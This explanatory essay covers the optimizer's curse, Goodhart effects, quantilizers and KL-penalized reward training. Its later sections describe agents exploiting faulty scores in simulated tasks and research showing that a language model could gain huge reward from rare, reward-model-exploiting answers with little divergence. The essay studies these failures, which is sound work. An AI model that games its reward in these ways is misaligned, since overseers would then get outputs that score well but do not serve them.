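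For example, suppose a company has enough users for ten large experiments with a noise standard deviation of 1, or 1,000 small ones with a noise standard deviation of 10. If the ideas' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adopting the idea with the highest estimate gains 1.09 on average from the large experiments and 0.32 from the small ones. But suppose instead that one idea in 500 is worth 50 and the rest are worth nothing. The ten large experiments probably include no good ideas, so the average gain is about 1. The 1,000 small experiments usually include at least one, and its estimate is usually the highest, so the average gain is about 42.

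The company in this example still has to know that its errors are normally distributed. If a software fault occasionally produced a false gain of 50, an apparent breakthrough could be the result of that fault, and the company should repeat the experiment before relying on it.

### The tails of scientific errors

*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared about 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities to find out how often large errors occur in science. Each quantity had at least five measurements with stated uncertainties. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty. If the errors were normal and the stated uncertainties correct, these ratios would follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.

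The table shows how often the ratio exceeded 2 and 5, along with the degrees of freedom of the Student-t distribution that fitted best.

| Field | Above 2 | Above 5 | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 1.6 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 2.8 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | – |

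Disagreements of more than five times the combined uncertainty were tens of thousands of times more common than the normal curve predicts, even in medicine. Bailey found the same pattern in measurements of fundamental constants, so scientific importance did not guarantee lighter tails. Some extreme cases were plain mistakes. One laboratory reported a water sample's radioactivity as 139,352 units, with an uncertainty of less than one unit, when the true figure was about 31.

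The study probably understates the problem in physics, where measurements published close together in time agreed more often than those published further apart. Researchers may check results that contradict their expectations more carefully, or use methods similar to their predecessors'. The comparisons between laboratories, where no such expectations could influence the results, had the heaviest tails.

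Because Bailey divided each difference by the stated uncertainties, the heavy tails partly reflect scientists misjudging their own accuracy. For a chooser who can judge accuracy only by the stated uncertainty, the effect is the same as in the health department's mixture of good and bad trials.

Tails also varied with the type of work. At the six national laboratories that had reported the most measurements, Bailey found fairly light tails for physical standards, such as length and mass, with about ten degrees of freedom. The same laboratories' chemical analyses, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, had much heavier tails, with about two degrees of freedom, so a good reputation did not rule out huge errors.

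Bailey's results describe measurement errors, and errors in profit forecasts or proposal ratings may behave differently. A rating from 1 to 10 cannot have an enormous error, but a profit forecast with a misplaced decimal point can. The results also don't cover how the true values are distributed, which affects how far to trust an extreme estimate. In medicine, if errors were distributed as in the worked example, a spectacular result would be doubtful if treatments' true effects were normally distributed, but much less doubtful if a few treatments had spectacular effects.

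## When the prior or the noise model is wrong

The proof that shrinkage removes the expected disappointment assumes that the chooser has the right prior and noise model. In practice, both are usually estimates or guesses. Some mistakes in them affect only the forecast, while others lead the chooser to the wrong option.

### Mistakes that affect only the forecast

In the ten-option example, the prior mean is 0, and the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, and the chosen option is worth 1.09 on average. A chooser who believes that the prior standard deviation is 2 multiplies the highest estimate by 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 and so expects 1.74 on average.

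| What the chooser assumes | Shrinkage factor | Average forecast | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prior | 0.5 | 1.09 | **1.09** |
| Prior standard deviation of 2 | 0.8 | 1.74 | **1.09** |
| Prior standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | **1.09** |
| Prior mean of 1 | 0.5 | 1.59 | **1.09** |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 2.18 | **1.09** |

The noise is equal, so the chooser takes the same option in every row, but the forecast still matters for other decisions. If the manager's projects have a prior mean of $10 million and both standard deviations are $5 million, a project with a forecast of $20 million is worth $15 million on average. A manager who uses a factor of 0.8 expects $18 million, so he turns down the lease worth $16 million and loses $1 million on average. A manager who uses 0.2 expects $12 million, and so would give up the project for a lease worth $13 million.

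*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's article, describes a puzzle about wide priors. As the assumed prior gets wider, the Bayesian estimates become almost the same as the raw ones, yet only the Bayesian ones are supposed to be free of disappointment. The proof of this averages over the distribution that the true values actually come from, while the chooser calculates posterior means from an assumed one. According to the post, people's priors will probably be too wide in general because they reflect ignorance, so part of the disappointment remains. In the table, the prior that is too wide leaves 60% of it.

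A hierarchical prior can correct some of this error. Suppose the chooser's guess of 1 for the prior mean has a standard deviation of 1, and the other assumptions are right. The average of the ten estimates is a better guide to the prior mean than that guess, so it gets five sixths of the weight, and the average forecast falls from 1.59 to 1.17.

A bad correction can also be worse than none. If the noise standard deviation were only 0.5, the right factor would be 0.8, and the raw estimate would overstate the winner's value by 20% of the estimate. A chooser who mistakenly thought the prior standard deviation was 0.25 would use a factor of 0.2 and understate the value by 60% of the estimate.

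### Mistakes that change the choice

Suppose two projects have forecasts of $25 million and $20 million, and the manager believes that both forecasts have a noise standard deviation of $5 million. The posterior means are $17.5 million and $15 million, so the manager chooses the first project. If the first forecast's noise standard deviation is actually $10 million, that project is worth $13 million on average, $2 million less than the second. The second project is the better choice whenever the first forecast's noise standard deviation is above about $7.1 million.

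When the noise is unequal, even a mistake about the shared prior can reverse the ranking of the options. In the earlier pair, one option had an estimate of 4 with a noise standard deviation of 3, and the other had an estimate of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 1. Their posterior means are 0.4 and 0.5 if the prior standard deviation is 1, but 1.23 and 0.8 if it is 2. The ranking changes at about 1.29, so if the correct value is 1, a chooser who overestimates it by 30% picks the wrong option.

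The shape of the noise matters too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a case where true values have a standard deviation of 1 and each estimate is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An estimate of 9 almost certainly belongs to an option worth −1, and an estimate of −8 to an option worth 2, so a Bayesian can remove nearly all the noise. With ten options, the Bayesian gets 1.54 on average, while someone who takes the highest estimate gets 1.12.

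But that gain depends on knowing the size of the error. If the chooser thinks it is 12 when it is actually 10, an option worth 2 with an estimate of 12 appears to be worth 0, while one worth 0.5 with an estimate of −9.5 appears to be worth 2.5. The chooser then nearly always picks an option with a negative error, expecting about 3.1 on average but getting about 1.12, which eliminates the gain.

Assuming normal noise when the noise is heavy-tailed is an even worse mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 options with Student-t noise, a chooser who assumed normal noise with the same standard deviation would take the option with the highest estimate, expect a value of about 3.5 and get 0.35.

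A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) uses coins to show that a Bayesian can do worse than chance. Suppose a chooser wants whichever of eleven coins lands heads most often. One is known to land heads 70% of the time. The other ten are fair, but the chooser's prior treats every frequency of heads as equally likely for each of them. The chooser flips each of the ten twice. Any coin that lands heads both times has a posterior mean of 75%, higher than the known coin's 70%, and there is a 94% chance that at least one does so. The chooser therefore picks the best coin only 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

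Another commenter replied that the chooser did not know the coins were fair, so the example revealed no fault in the reasoning. The first commenter agreed but said that real priors are almost always wrong in some similar way.

### The claim that Bayes beats Goodhart

In 2011, *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later made the same claim about regressional Goodhart in MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018). The argument has four steps:

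1. Regressional Goodhart is a predictable disappointment.
2. The posterior mean already allows for everything that the evidence implies, so nobody with the same evidence can predict whether it is too high or too low.
3. This remains true after the chooser selects the option with the highest posterior mean.
4. Choosing by posterior mean therefore leaves no predictable disappointment.

*Embedded Agency* sums up the remedy as "just use Bayes!" but cautions that the calculation is often too difficult to do and that the result can be trusted only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

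In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (June 2019), Demski withdrew the claim, even for regressional Goodhart. The problem is the word "predict" in step 2. The posterior mean is never predictably wrong by the chooser's own probabilities, but those probabilities may not match what happens. Demski therefore also asks for calibration, so that no rule based on the size of the estimates could systematically improve them.

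The chooser who assumes a prior standard deviation of 2 fails this test. Over many decisions, the chosen options are worth about 63% of their forecasts, and anyone with the records could correct the forecasts by multiplying them by 0.63. But if the chooser's model gives no probability to any other prior, applying Bayes' rule correctly will never change the shrinkage factor, however many forecasts prove too high.

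### When none of the hypotheses is true

The obvious fix is to consider several priors and use the evidence to choose between them. This works if one of them is correct. Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the chooser gives some probability.

Suppose a manager considers only two hypotheses, that 40% of small pilot projects succeed or that 60% do, and starts with equal confidence in each. In fact, each pilot has a 50% chance of success. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so eight more successes than failures give odds of about 26 to 1. After 100 pilots, there is a 48% chance that the manager is more than 95% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. After 10,000 pilots, the chance is 94%. If the pilots continue long enough, the manager will repeatedly switch from near-certainty in one hypothesis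 to near-certainty in the other.

The manager's forecasts are also uncalibrated, because when the manager predicts a success rate of nearly 60%, only half the next projects succeed. Someone who counted successes would predict the rate correctly without any prior. Demski points out that some non-Bayesian methods guarantee calibration, while Bayesian methods usually need realizability to guarantee it.

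Demski and Garrabrant describe one guarantee that Bayesian updating offers even without realizability. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the updater's total score never falls below any hypothesis's total by more than the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. For the manager, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69. The manager therefore can't predict much worse than the better of the two hypotheses, but the guarantee is little help when both are wrong.

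*Embedded Agency* argues that realizability will usually fail for anyone who is part of the world they are trying to understand, because a complete model of that world would have to include the modeller. The manager has a more ordinary problem, which is that a list of possible noise levels may include every plausible standard deviation and still not account for an analyst's misplaced decimal point.

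### Data help least at the extremes

Records of past estimates can correct many of these mistakes, but they provide the least evidence about the highest estimates. With 1,000 options, and standard deviations of 1 for both the true values and the errors, about 160 estimates fall between 1 and 2, but only about two exceed 4, and the highest averages 4.6. The chooser can therefore learn from experience how far to shrink a typical estimate, but the correction to the highest one comes mostly from the assumed shape of the distributions.

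The table compares three models that are almost identical for ordinary options. In the first, true values and noise are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, one option in 1,000 is a breakthrough worth exactly 5. In the third, a fault adds 5 to one estimate in 1,000.

| Model | Expected true value, estimate of 2 | Expected true value, estimate of 5 |
|---|---|---|
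| Normal distributions only | 1.00 | **2.50** |
| Rare breakthroughs | 1.00 | **3.56** |
| Rare faults | 1.00 | **1.65** |

Records of 100 past options have a 90% chance of including no breakthrough, or no fault if the third model is true. The chooser would then have almost no way to tell which model is right. Even a past estimate of 5 wouldn't settle the question unless someone had measured that option again, because a breakthrough and a fault produce similar scores. Carefully remeasuring a few options with very high estimates is therefore more useful here than collecting hundreds of extra records of ordinary options.

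Empirical Bayes has the same weakness, since it fits the prior mainly to the middle of the distribution. Demski similarly concludes that people who have often seen their own estimates turn out too high will learn to lower them, but that this gives little protection for values they have rarely seen.

### The effect one level up

*AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, generalises the problem. An ideal Bayesian would use a prior that captured everything known about the options, and the best possible policy would be to choose the option with the highest posterior mean. A real chooser has only an approximation to that prior, so the posterior mean they calculate is a proxy for the ideal one. Choosing the option with the highest calculated mean favours options that the approximation overrates.

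The chooser could put a prior over possible priors, but that would also be an approximation and would have the same problem. The team hoped that the first round of Bayesian reasoning would reduce the error but doubted that more rounds would help. Their intuition was that a second round could capture the chooser's knowledge better only if the chooser had done the first one badly. They said they were still confused about what a correct prior would be.

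In the example of ten options, adding another level reduces the error caused by a prior that is too wide. The raw estimates overstate the winner's value by 1.09 on average, and the prior that is too wide reduces this to 0.65. Suppose instead that the chooser gives equal weight to prior standard deviations of 1 and 2, then updates on all ten estimates. If the estimates vary by the expected amount, the odds become about 5 to 1 in favour of 1, the correct value. The shrinkage factor is then 0.55, and the forecast for an estimate of 2.18 is 1.20, only 0.11 too high.

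But if the chooser considers only 2 and 3, the shrinkage factors are 0.8 and 0.9, and any weighted average of them is at least 0.8. The average overestimate therefore cannot fall below 0.65, however the chooser divides confidence between these priors or between different opinions about how to divide it. An extra level reduces the error when it adds a better hypothesis or gives the data more weight, but not when it only averages the same wrong hypotheses again.

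Searching more options increases the remaining error. With the prior that is too wide, the overestimate grows from 0.65 for ten options to 1.4 for 1,000, although it stays at 60% of what it would be without correction. The choice is still right in this case, but when the chooser is wrong about the relative noise or the tails, a longer search can also turn up more options that look good only because of the mistake.

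### Uncertainty about the goal

Demski's post was partly a reply to Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn what people want. Armstrong had argued that a system that properly represented its uncertainty about people's goals would no longer have a Goodhart problem. Demski doubted this because an average of several slightly wrong goals is also slightly wrong.

Suppose a system scores plans from 0 to 10 on each possible goal and gives the true goal a probability of 40%. A balanced plan scores 5 on every goal. Another plan scores 10 on all the wrong goals and 0 on the true one, for a weighted average of 6, so the system prefers it. Demski first estimated that the true goal needs a probability above one half to be guaranteed any consideration, though candidate goals would usually overlap enough to reduce the danger.

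In reply, Armstrong agreed that the true goal must be among the candidates, but he proposed to guarantee this by defining it as the outcome of a procedure for working out people's preferences. He also argued that the system would not have to foresee every future problem, as long as it could recognize one when it arose. Finally, he pointed out that the figure of one half assumes that value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something essential lowered the score on the true goal by 100 points, the second plan would average −34 and the system would reject it.

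Demski was still inclined to look for methods that did not assume realizability, partly because people may not have an exact goal for a system to find. Armstrong thought they agreed that extra information could reduce Goodhart effects, but that it was unclear whether such information could eliminate them.

Armstrong has also shown that uncertainty need not lead to moderation. He imagines a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct one of two squares. It gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being correct and the right square 49.9%. Over 100 turns, staying on the left earns 50.1 points on average, while dividing the time equally earns 50, minus whatever the robot loses in crossing. The robot should therefore stay on the left forever. Even someone who cared only about the right square would prefer a policy of staying on the likelier square to constant crossing, if they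 had to choose before knowing which square was likelier.

With diminishing returns, the robot does better by dividing its time between the squares. If the points earned equalled the square root of the turns spent on the correct square, staying on the left would earn 5.0 on average and dividing the time would earn 7.1. Armstrong found that even a very gradual decline in returns would make the robot keep going back to both squares. The moderate policy in this example comes from how the goal rewards extra turns, so a designer who wrongly assumed constant returns would get an extreme policy even with accurate probabilities.

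In *All I know is Goodhart*, also from 2019, Armstrong considers a chooser who knows only that the proxy may differ from the goal. If the difference is as likely to be positive as negative for every plan, it averages zero, and the plan with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected value. To have a reason to choose another plan, the chooser needs to know something about the direction of the error.

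Armstrong's example is a factory that wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. If the factory knows that the plan with the most pieces would produce fewer nails than it makes now, it has a reason to avoid that plan. A commenter objected that the factory might then choose a very different plan that it had learned nothing about and that produced nearly as many pieces. Armstrong accepted that one piece of information could not do much and intended to add more.

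### Can any prior settle the choice?

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, doubts that explicit priors can solve the optimizer's curse where data are scarce. In an essay for Coverage Critic, he calls "choose the right prior" a wrong-way reduction. The term comes from David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions*, published on Meaningness, and means replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. Few charitable programmes have records that compare forecasts with measured results, and some causes are too new to have any.

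Christian Smith gives the example of estimating the chance that a human brain will be copied into a computer in his lifetime. He first guesses 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. If success would make a grant worth $10 billion, the grant's expected value is $1 million, $100 million or $10 million under those guesses. A donor deciding whether to spend $5 million on it would decline under the first guess and accept under the other two, so the decision depends on which guess the donor happens to use.

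Christian Smith also criticizes Karnofsky's preference for an intuitive prior over a formal one that leaves out much of what a person has learned. If Karnofsky could describe his intuitive prior, he could use it in a formula. If he cannot, Smith thinks calling the result a Bayesian adjustment makes ordinary critical thinking sound more mathematical than it is.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a donor who rejects explicit priors still has an implicit one. If typical projects are worth $10 million, a manager who instinctively cuts a $20 million forecast to $14 million has in effect used a shrinkage factor of 0.4. A donor who finds several priors equally reasonable can average over them.

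This reply is correct but incomplete, because averaging over priors replaces disagreement about the prior with disagreement about the weights. In the pair of options whose order depends on the prior, suppose the chooser is unsure whether the prior standard deviation is 1 or 2. The noisier option has the higher average if the wider prior has more than about 19% of the weight after the chooser has seen the estimates. Writing the priors down makes it possible to calculate that threshold. If everyone's weights fall on the same side of it, they can agree on the choice without agreeing on the prior.

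Christian Smith defends informal judgment by pointing to venture capitalists, who have a lot of money at stake and rarely make Bayesian calculations. A critic who had worked briefly for a small venture capital firm replied that such investors use cruder numerical estimates than charity evaluators and, in the critic's experience, never correct for the optimizer's curse. Neither gave evidence about whose forecasts were more accurate.

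Christian Smith advises favouring options that look good under several different models and funding work whose results can be measured. He applies this to mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where most infections are light. GiveWell's estimates for such programmes extrapolate from a study in an area with much heavier infections, and he would rather survey experts about the value of treating light ones. Another critic noted that the curse would still apply, because an option may look good under unusually many models by luck. Christian Smith agreed that informal methods are subject to it too.

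## Errors that the search itself produces

A manager could know exactly how forecasts and true values were related in the firm's past projects and still choose badly. Simple shrinkage assumes that each option's error is a random draw that doesn't depend on who examines the option or why. Under that assumption, searching for the highest estimate tends to find large errors but does not cause them, so records of ordinary options show how far to lower the estimate. This correction fails if the search alters the options, if it reaches options unlike those in the records, or if other people shape the options to score well.

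Manheim and Garrabrant call these problems causal, extremal and adversarial Goodhart, and separate them from the regressional kind that comes from noise alone.

### How a search can break a good proxy

Suppose a company cares about both output and machine maintenance at its factories but measures only output. Well-run factories do both well, so high output usually goes with good maintenance. If the company is choosing an existing factory for a new contract, output is a reasonable guide, and differences in maintenance act like noise. But if the company orders a factory to raise output, the manager can move mechanics onto the production line. Output then rises because less maintenance gets done, so high output no longer goes with good maintenance.

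In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. An omitted factor alone does not make a case causal. If someone only selects among existing options, Manheim and Garrabrant treat the omitted factor as extra noise or as a fault in the model. Their example of an intervention is a planner who relies on a model of wind speeds and builds so many windmills that they change the wind.

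Extremal Goodhart can occur without any intervention. Suppose a shop chain has tried advertising budgets of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, which brought in profits of $9 million, $16 million and $21 million. A straight line fits these results to within $0.7 million. A program that uses this line to choose a budget of up to $10 million will choose the full $10 million, for which the line predicts a profit of $63 million. But if profit really follows the curve 10b − b², where b is the budget in millions, a $10 million budget earns no profit, and the best budget is $5 million. The line was accurate within the range of the chain's data, but the program chose a budget far outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe changes of regime, such as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

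In adversarial Goodhart, someone else exploits the proxy. Suppose analysts add $1 million to a project's forecast for every letter of interest from a possible customer, because letters used to be worth about that much. Once sponsors learn this, they can ask their friends for letters. If every sponsor collected ten, the manager could subtract $10 million from every forecast and the ranking would stay the same. But sponsors of weak projects have the most to gain, so a worthless project with 25 letters could rank above a good one with an honest forecast of $20 million.

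### Happiness without beauty

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives a small example of the first problem. The world contains x units of happiness and y units of beauty, neither of which can be negative, and its true value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Each extra unit of happiness or beauty therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state within this limit has equal amounts of happiness and beauty, about 3.32 units each, for a true value of about 6.64.

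Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so a planner maximizes happiness alone. The table shows one path the planner might take from a world with 3 units of each.

| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | **6.00** |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | **6.58** |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | **6.00** |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | **5.17** |
| 4.25 | 0 | **4.25** |

At first the planner can use spare resources to increase happiness, and the true value rises. After that, each further gain in happiness requires a larger sacrifice of beauty. Gaining the final 0.08 units of happiness reduces beauty by a whole unit.

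Shrinkage cannot repair this, because a constant shrinkage factor keeps the scores in the same order and the state with no beauty still comes first. There is also no overestimate to correct, since the final score equals the true value exactly, whereas the starting state's score was 3 units too low. The planner needs to know about the trade-off. Along the boundary of feasible states, the true value is x + log₂(20 − 2ˣ), which rises until x reaches 3.32 and then falls. A planner who knew this formula could choose the best state directly.

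#### When leaving something out does harm

Neth's example uses a model from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that maximizing a proxy drives every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. The proof assumes that every feature uses resources, that the amount used changes smoothly enough to allow such exchanges, and that more of any counted feature always raises the proxy.

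To show that the outcome is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a further condition, called compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of affordable states that reach that level, ignoring the features' lower limits, is closed and bounded. Nobody can then keep pushing a feature in one direction without either running out of resources or falling below that level. They showed that the condition holds exactly when, for any proxy and any level of true value, maximizing the proxy would end below that level if some omitted feature could fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10, for example, the planner would end with 4.32 units of happiness and a true value of −5.68.

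Neth's first objection is that compactness is too weak to show that maximizing the proxy does harm, because the lower limits may not be low. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for a true value of 4, the planner again ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the start. Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the starting point.

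The second is that compactness is too strong, because it cannot hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1 but ranks every state in the same order. The planner still chooses the same corner and passes over the same better states, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every feasible state that reduces it to its minimum is worse than the present. This separates the two starting points correctly, since a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, which is less than the starting point worth 6 but more than the one worth 4. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the planner can use it to identify what to investigate, namely whether so much of the present's value comes from something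 unmeasured that no gain elsewhere could make up for its loss.

These results show where the search ends, but not how soon the decline begins. Neth considers stopping as soon as the true value starts to fall, which on the path in the table would mean stopping at 6.58. But someone who cannot measure beauty may not notice the fall, and other effects may appear only after a delay. It can be better to measure everything that matters, even at some loss of value. In the example, this would be worthwhile if the loss were less than 2.4 units, the difference between the best state and the one the planner reaches.

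### Shrinkage never calls for a lottery

If the highest score can be so misleading, it may seem safer to avoid maximizing at all. Suppose the chooser picks option i with probability pᵢ, and the option's posterior mean is mᵢ. The expected true value of this lottery is:

**p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ**

The expected value of choosing at random among the options is the average of their posterior means, weighted by the probability of choosing each one. This average cannot exceed the largest posterior mean, so under any fixed posterior, the option with the largest mean is at least as good as any random choice.

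Whatever the kind of error, the chooser should take the single option with the highest posterior mean. With heavy-tailed noise, that option may not have the highest estimate. The rule also holds if the chooser suspects that sponsors have padded the highest forecasts, as long as the posterior accounts for that suspicion.

The option with the highest posterior mean can have a less extreme score than others, but choosing at random never does better in expectation than choosing that option. A lottery can still help if the chooser's rule affects the options. If sponsors know that the manager will draw one of the ten highest forecasts at random, they gain less by padding a forecast to move it from fifth place to first. The posterior then depends on the rule the manager adopts. The other main reason to use a lottery is that the chooser has no posterior they trust.

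### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) introduces a method for that situation, called a quantilizer. A quantilizer needs a proxy score and a trusted distribution of actions, for example one that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by score and draws at random from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top 10%. MIRI illustrates the aim with a system told to make money on the stock market. The system might cause a crash if it simply maximized its winnings. Human traders rarely do anything that would cause a crash, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely do so either.

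Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The guarantee takes two steps:

1. The top fraction has a total probability of q under the trusted distribution. Drawing only from that fraction divides the probability of each action in it by q and gives every other action a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary counts only in part.) So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
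2. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a), which is at most the sum of γ(a)c(a)/q.

**expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution**

Suppose a firm scores 1,000 plans that it trusts equally, and one of them would cost it $10 million that the score does not include. Picking a plan at random has an expected cost of $10,000. Picking at random from the top-scoring tenth has an expected cost of at most $100,000. Picking the plan with the highest score costs $10 million if that plan is the disastrous one.

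#### Ignorance of the error

The guarantee requires no prior, noise variance or shrinkage factor, and it holds for every possible cost, even one an enemy designed to do the most damage. A chooser who can put probabilities on the costs has no reason to randomize. If each of the 1,000 plans is equally likely to be the disastrous one, whatever its score, the highest-scoring plan has the same expected cost as a random plan, $10,000, and the firm should take it. If high-scoring plans are more likely to be disastrous, the firm should subtract each plan's expected cost from its score and choose the plan with the highest result.

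Without such probabilities, a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any rule that always keeps the bound. A rule that gives any action more probability than γ(a)/q breaks the bound if all the cost falls on that action. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as this limit allows.

The chooser still has to choose q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee in terms of true value. If hidden costs average at most k over the trusted distribution, the expected true value is at least the average score of the top fraction q minus k/q. The table applies this bound to scores with a standard normal distribution and a k of 0.1.

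| Fraction drawn from | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 | **−0.10** |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.2 | **0.60** |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.5 | **0.90** |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.0 | **0.75** |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10.0 | **−7.33** |

The guarantee is best at about the top fifth, so someone who wants protection against the worst case benefits from restraint. With ordinary noise, the average true value would keep increasing further down the table.

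#### Where the guarantee fails

A quantilizer's guarantee covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits. People's usual actions might have large unmeasured benefits and equally large unmeasured harms that cancel out on average, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits. Carey proves that if the hidden part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits do not, the best guarantee always comes from either maximizing the score or copying, rather than from anything in between.

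MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ten separate draws with a q of 0.1 can make a sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The bound is then almost worthless for a cost that depends on the whole sequence.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. A car that was supposed to reach a finish line scored points for being far to the right, a hopping robot that was supposed to travel scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score in an unintended way by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that maximized the score exploited the fault in all three tasks. Quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximizers. One of them, which used the top 1% of demonstrations, clearly beat a program that copied all the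 demonstrations, but only on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The programs only approximated a true quantilizer, so the results reflect errors in learning as well as the method itself.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a broader criticism, that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws from to the extent that it is more powerful. The guarantee has the same trade-off, since a smaller q raises both the average score and the possible harm. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much better than ordinary an action has to be.

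### Penalizing distance from the original model

Another approach subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour from the score, but the form of the penalty matters. *when to use quantilization* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that maximizing an action's score minus a penalty for its rarity will usually still lead to a single action, because this objective is also linear in the probabilities. That action could do unlimited hidden harm.

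Developers of language models commonly penalize the whole distribution of answers instead. They train a model to earn high scores from a reward model while staying close to the model they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives the answer y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it with probability π(y), the divergence is:

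**KL = the sum over all answers of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))**

Training then aims to maximize the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the divergence is not linear in the probabilities, the best policy normally spreads probability across multiple answers, in proportion to π₀(y) × exp(reward/β).

Penalizing divergence with weight β works well if the reward is the true value plus independent, light-tailed error. Suppose the true value and the error are both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β at 1, the best policy has an average reward of 2, an average true value of 1 and a divergence of 1. Halving β doubles the average reward and true value and raises the divergence to 4. On average, half the reward is error at every setting, as the shrinkage formula predicts. The average true value still grows without limit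 as β falls toward 0, consistent with what Kwa and colleagues proved for light-tailed errors.

#### A large score at almost no cost

The penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. The policy behaves almost exactly like that model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward.

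One such policy raises the probability of exceeding a high reward t to c/t, for some fixed number c. Answers with rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average reward, however large t is. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t increases.

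The table shows the divergence for c = 10. The average reward rises by about 15 in every row in the heavy-tailed case, where P is 1/t³, and by about 10 in the borderline exponential case, where P is e^−t.

| Reward t | Chance of exceeding it under the new policy | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

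If the true value is light-tailed, a policy whose divergence from the original model is near zero has almost the same average true value as that model. The extra reward is then almost all error. This part of the argument holds even if the error and the true value are dependent.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, and that the true value might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set level. A model that already gets a huge reward from rare faulty answers could increase it by making those answers more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

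#### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues also examined two public reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or parts of words) with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on the written texts. The shape of the distribution was ambiguous for Starling on random strings.

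Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would rate as highly as possible. The best one they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 for the Llama model, while raising its average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, the model could instead restrict itself to the best one in about 600,000 of its ordinary answers. This is evidence against the heavy-tailed failure in these models, although a better search might find worse strings.

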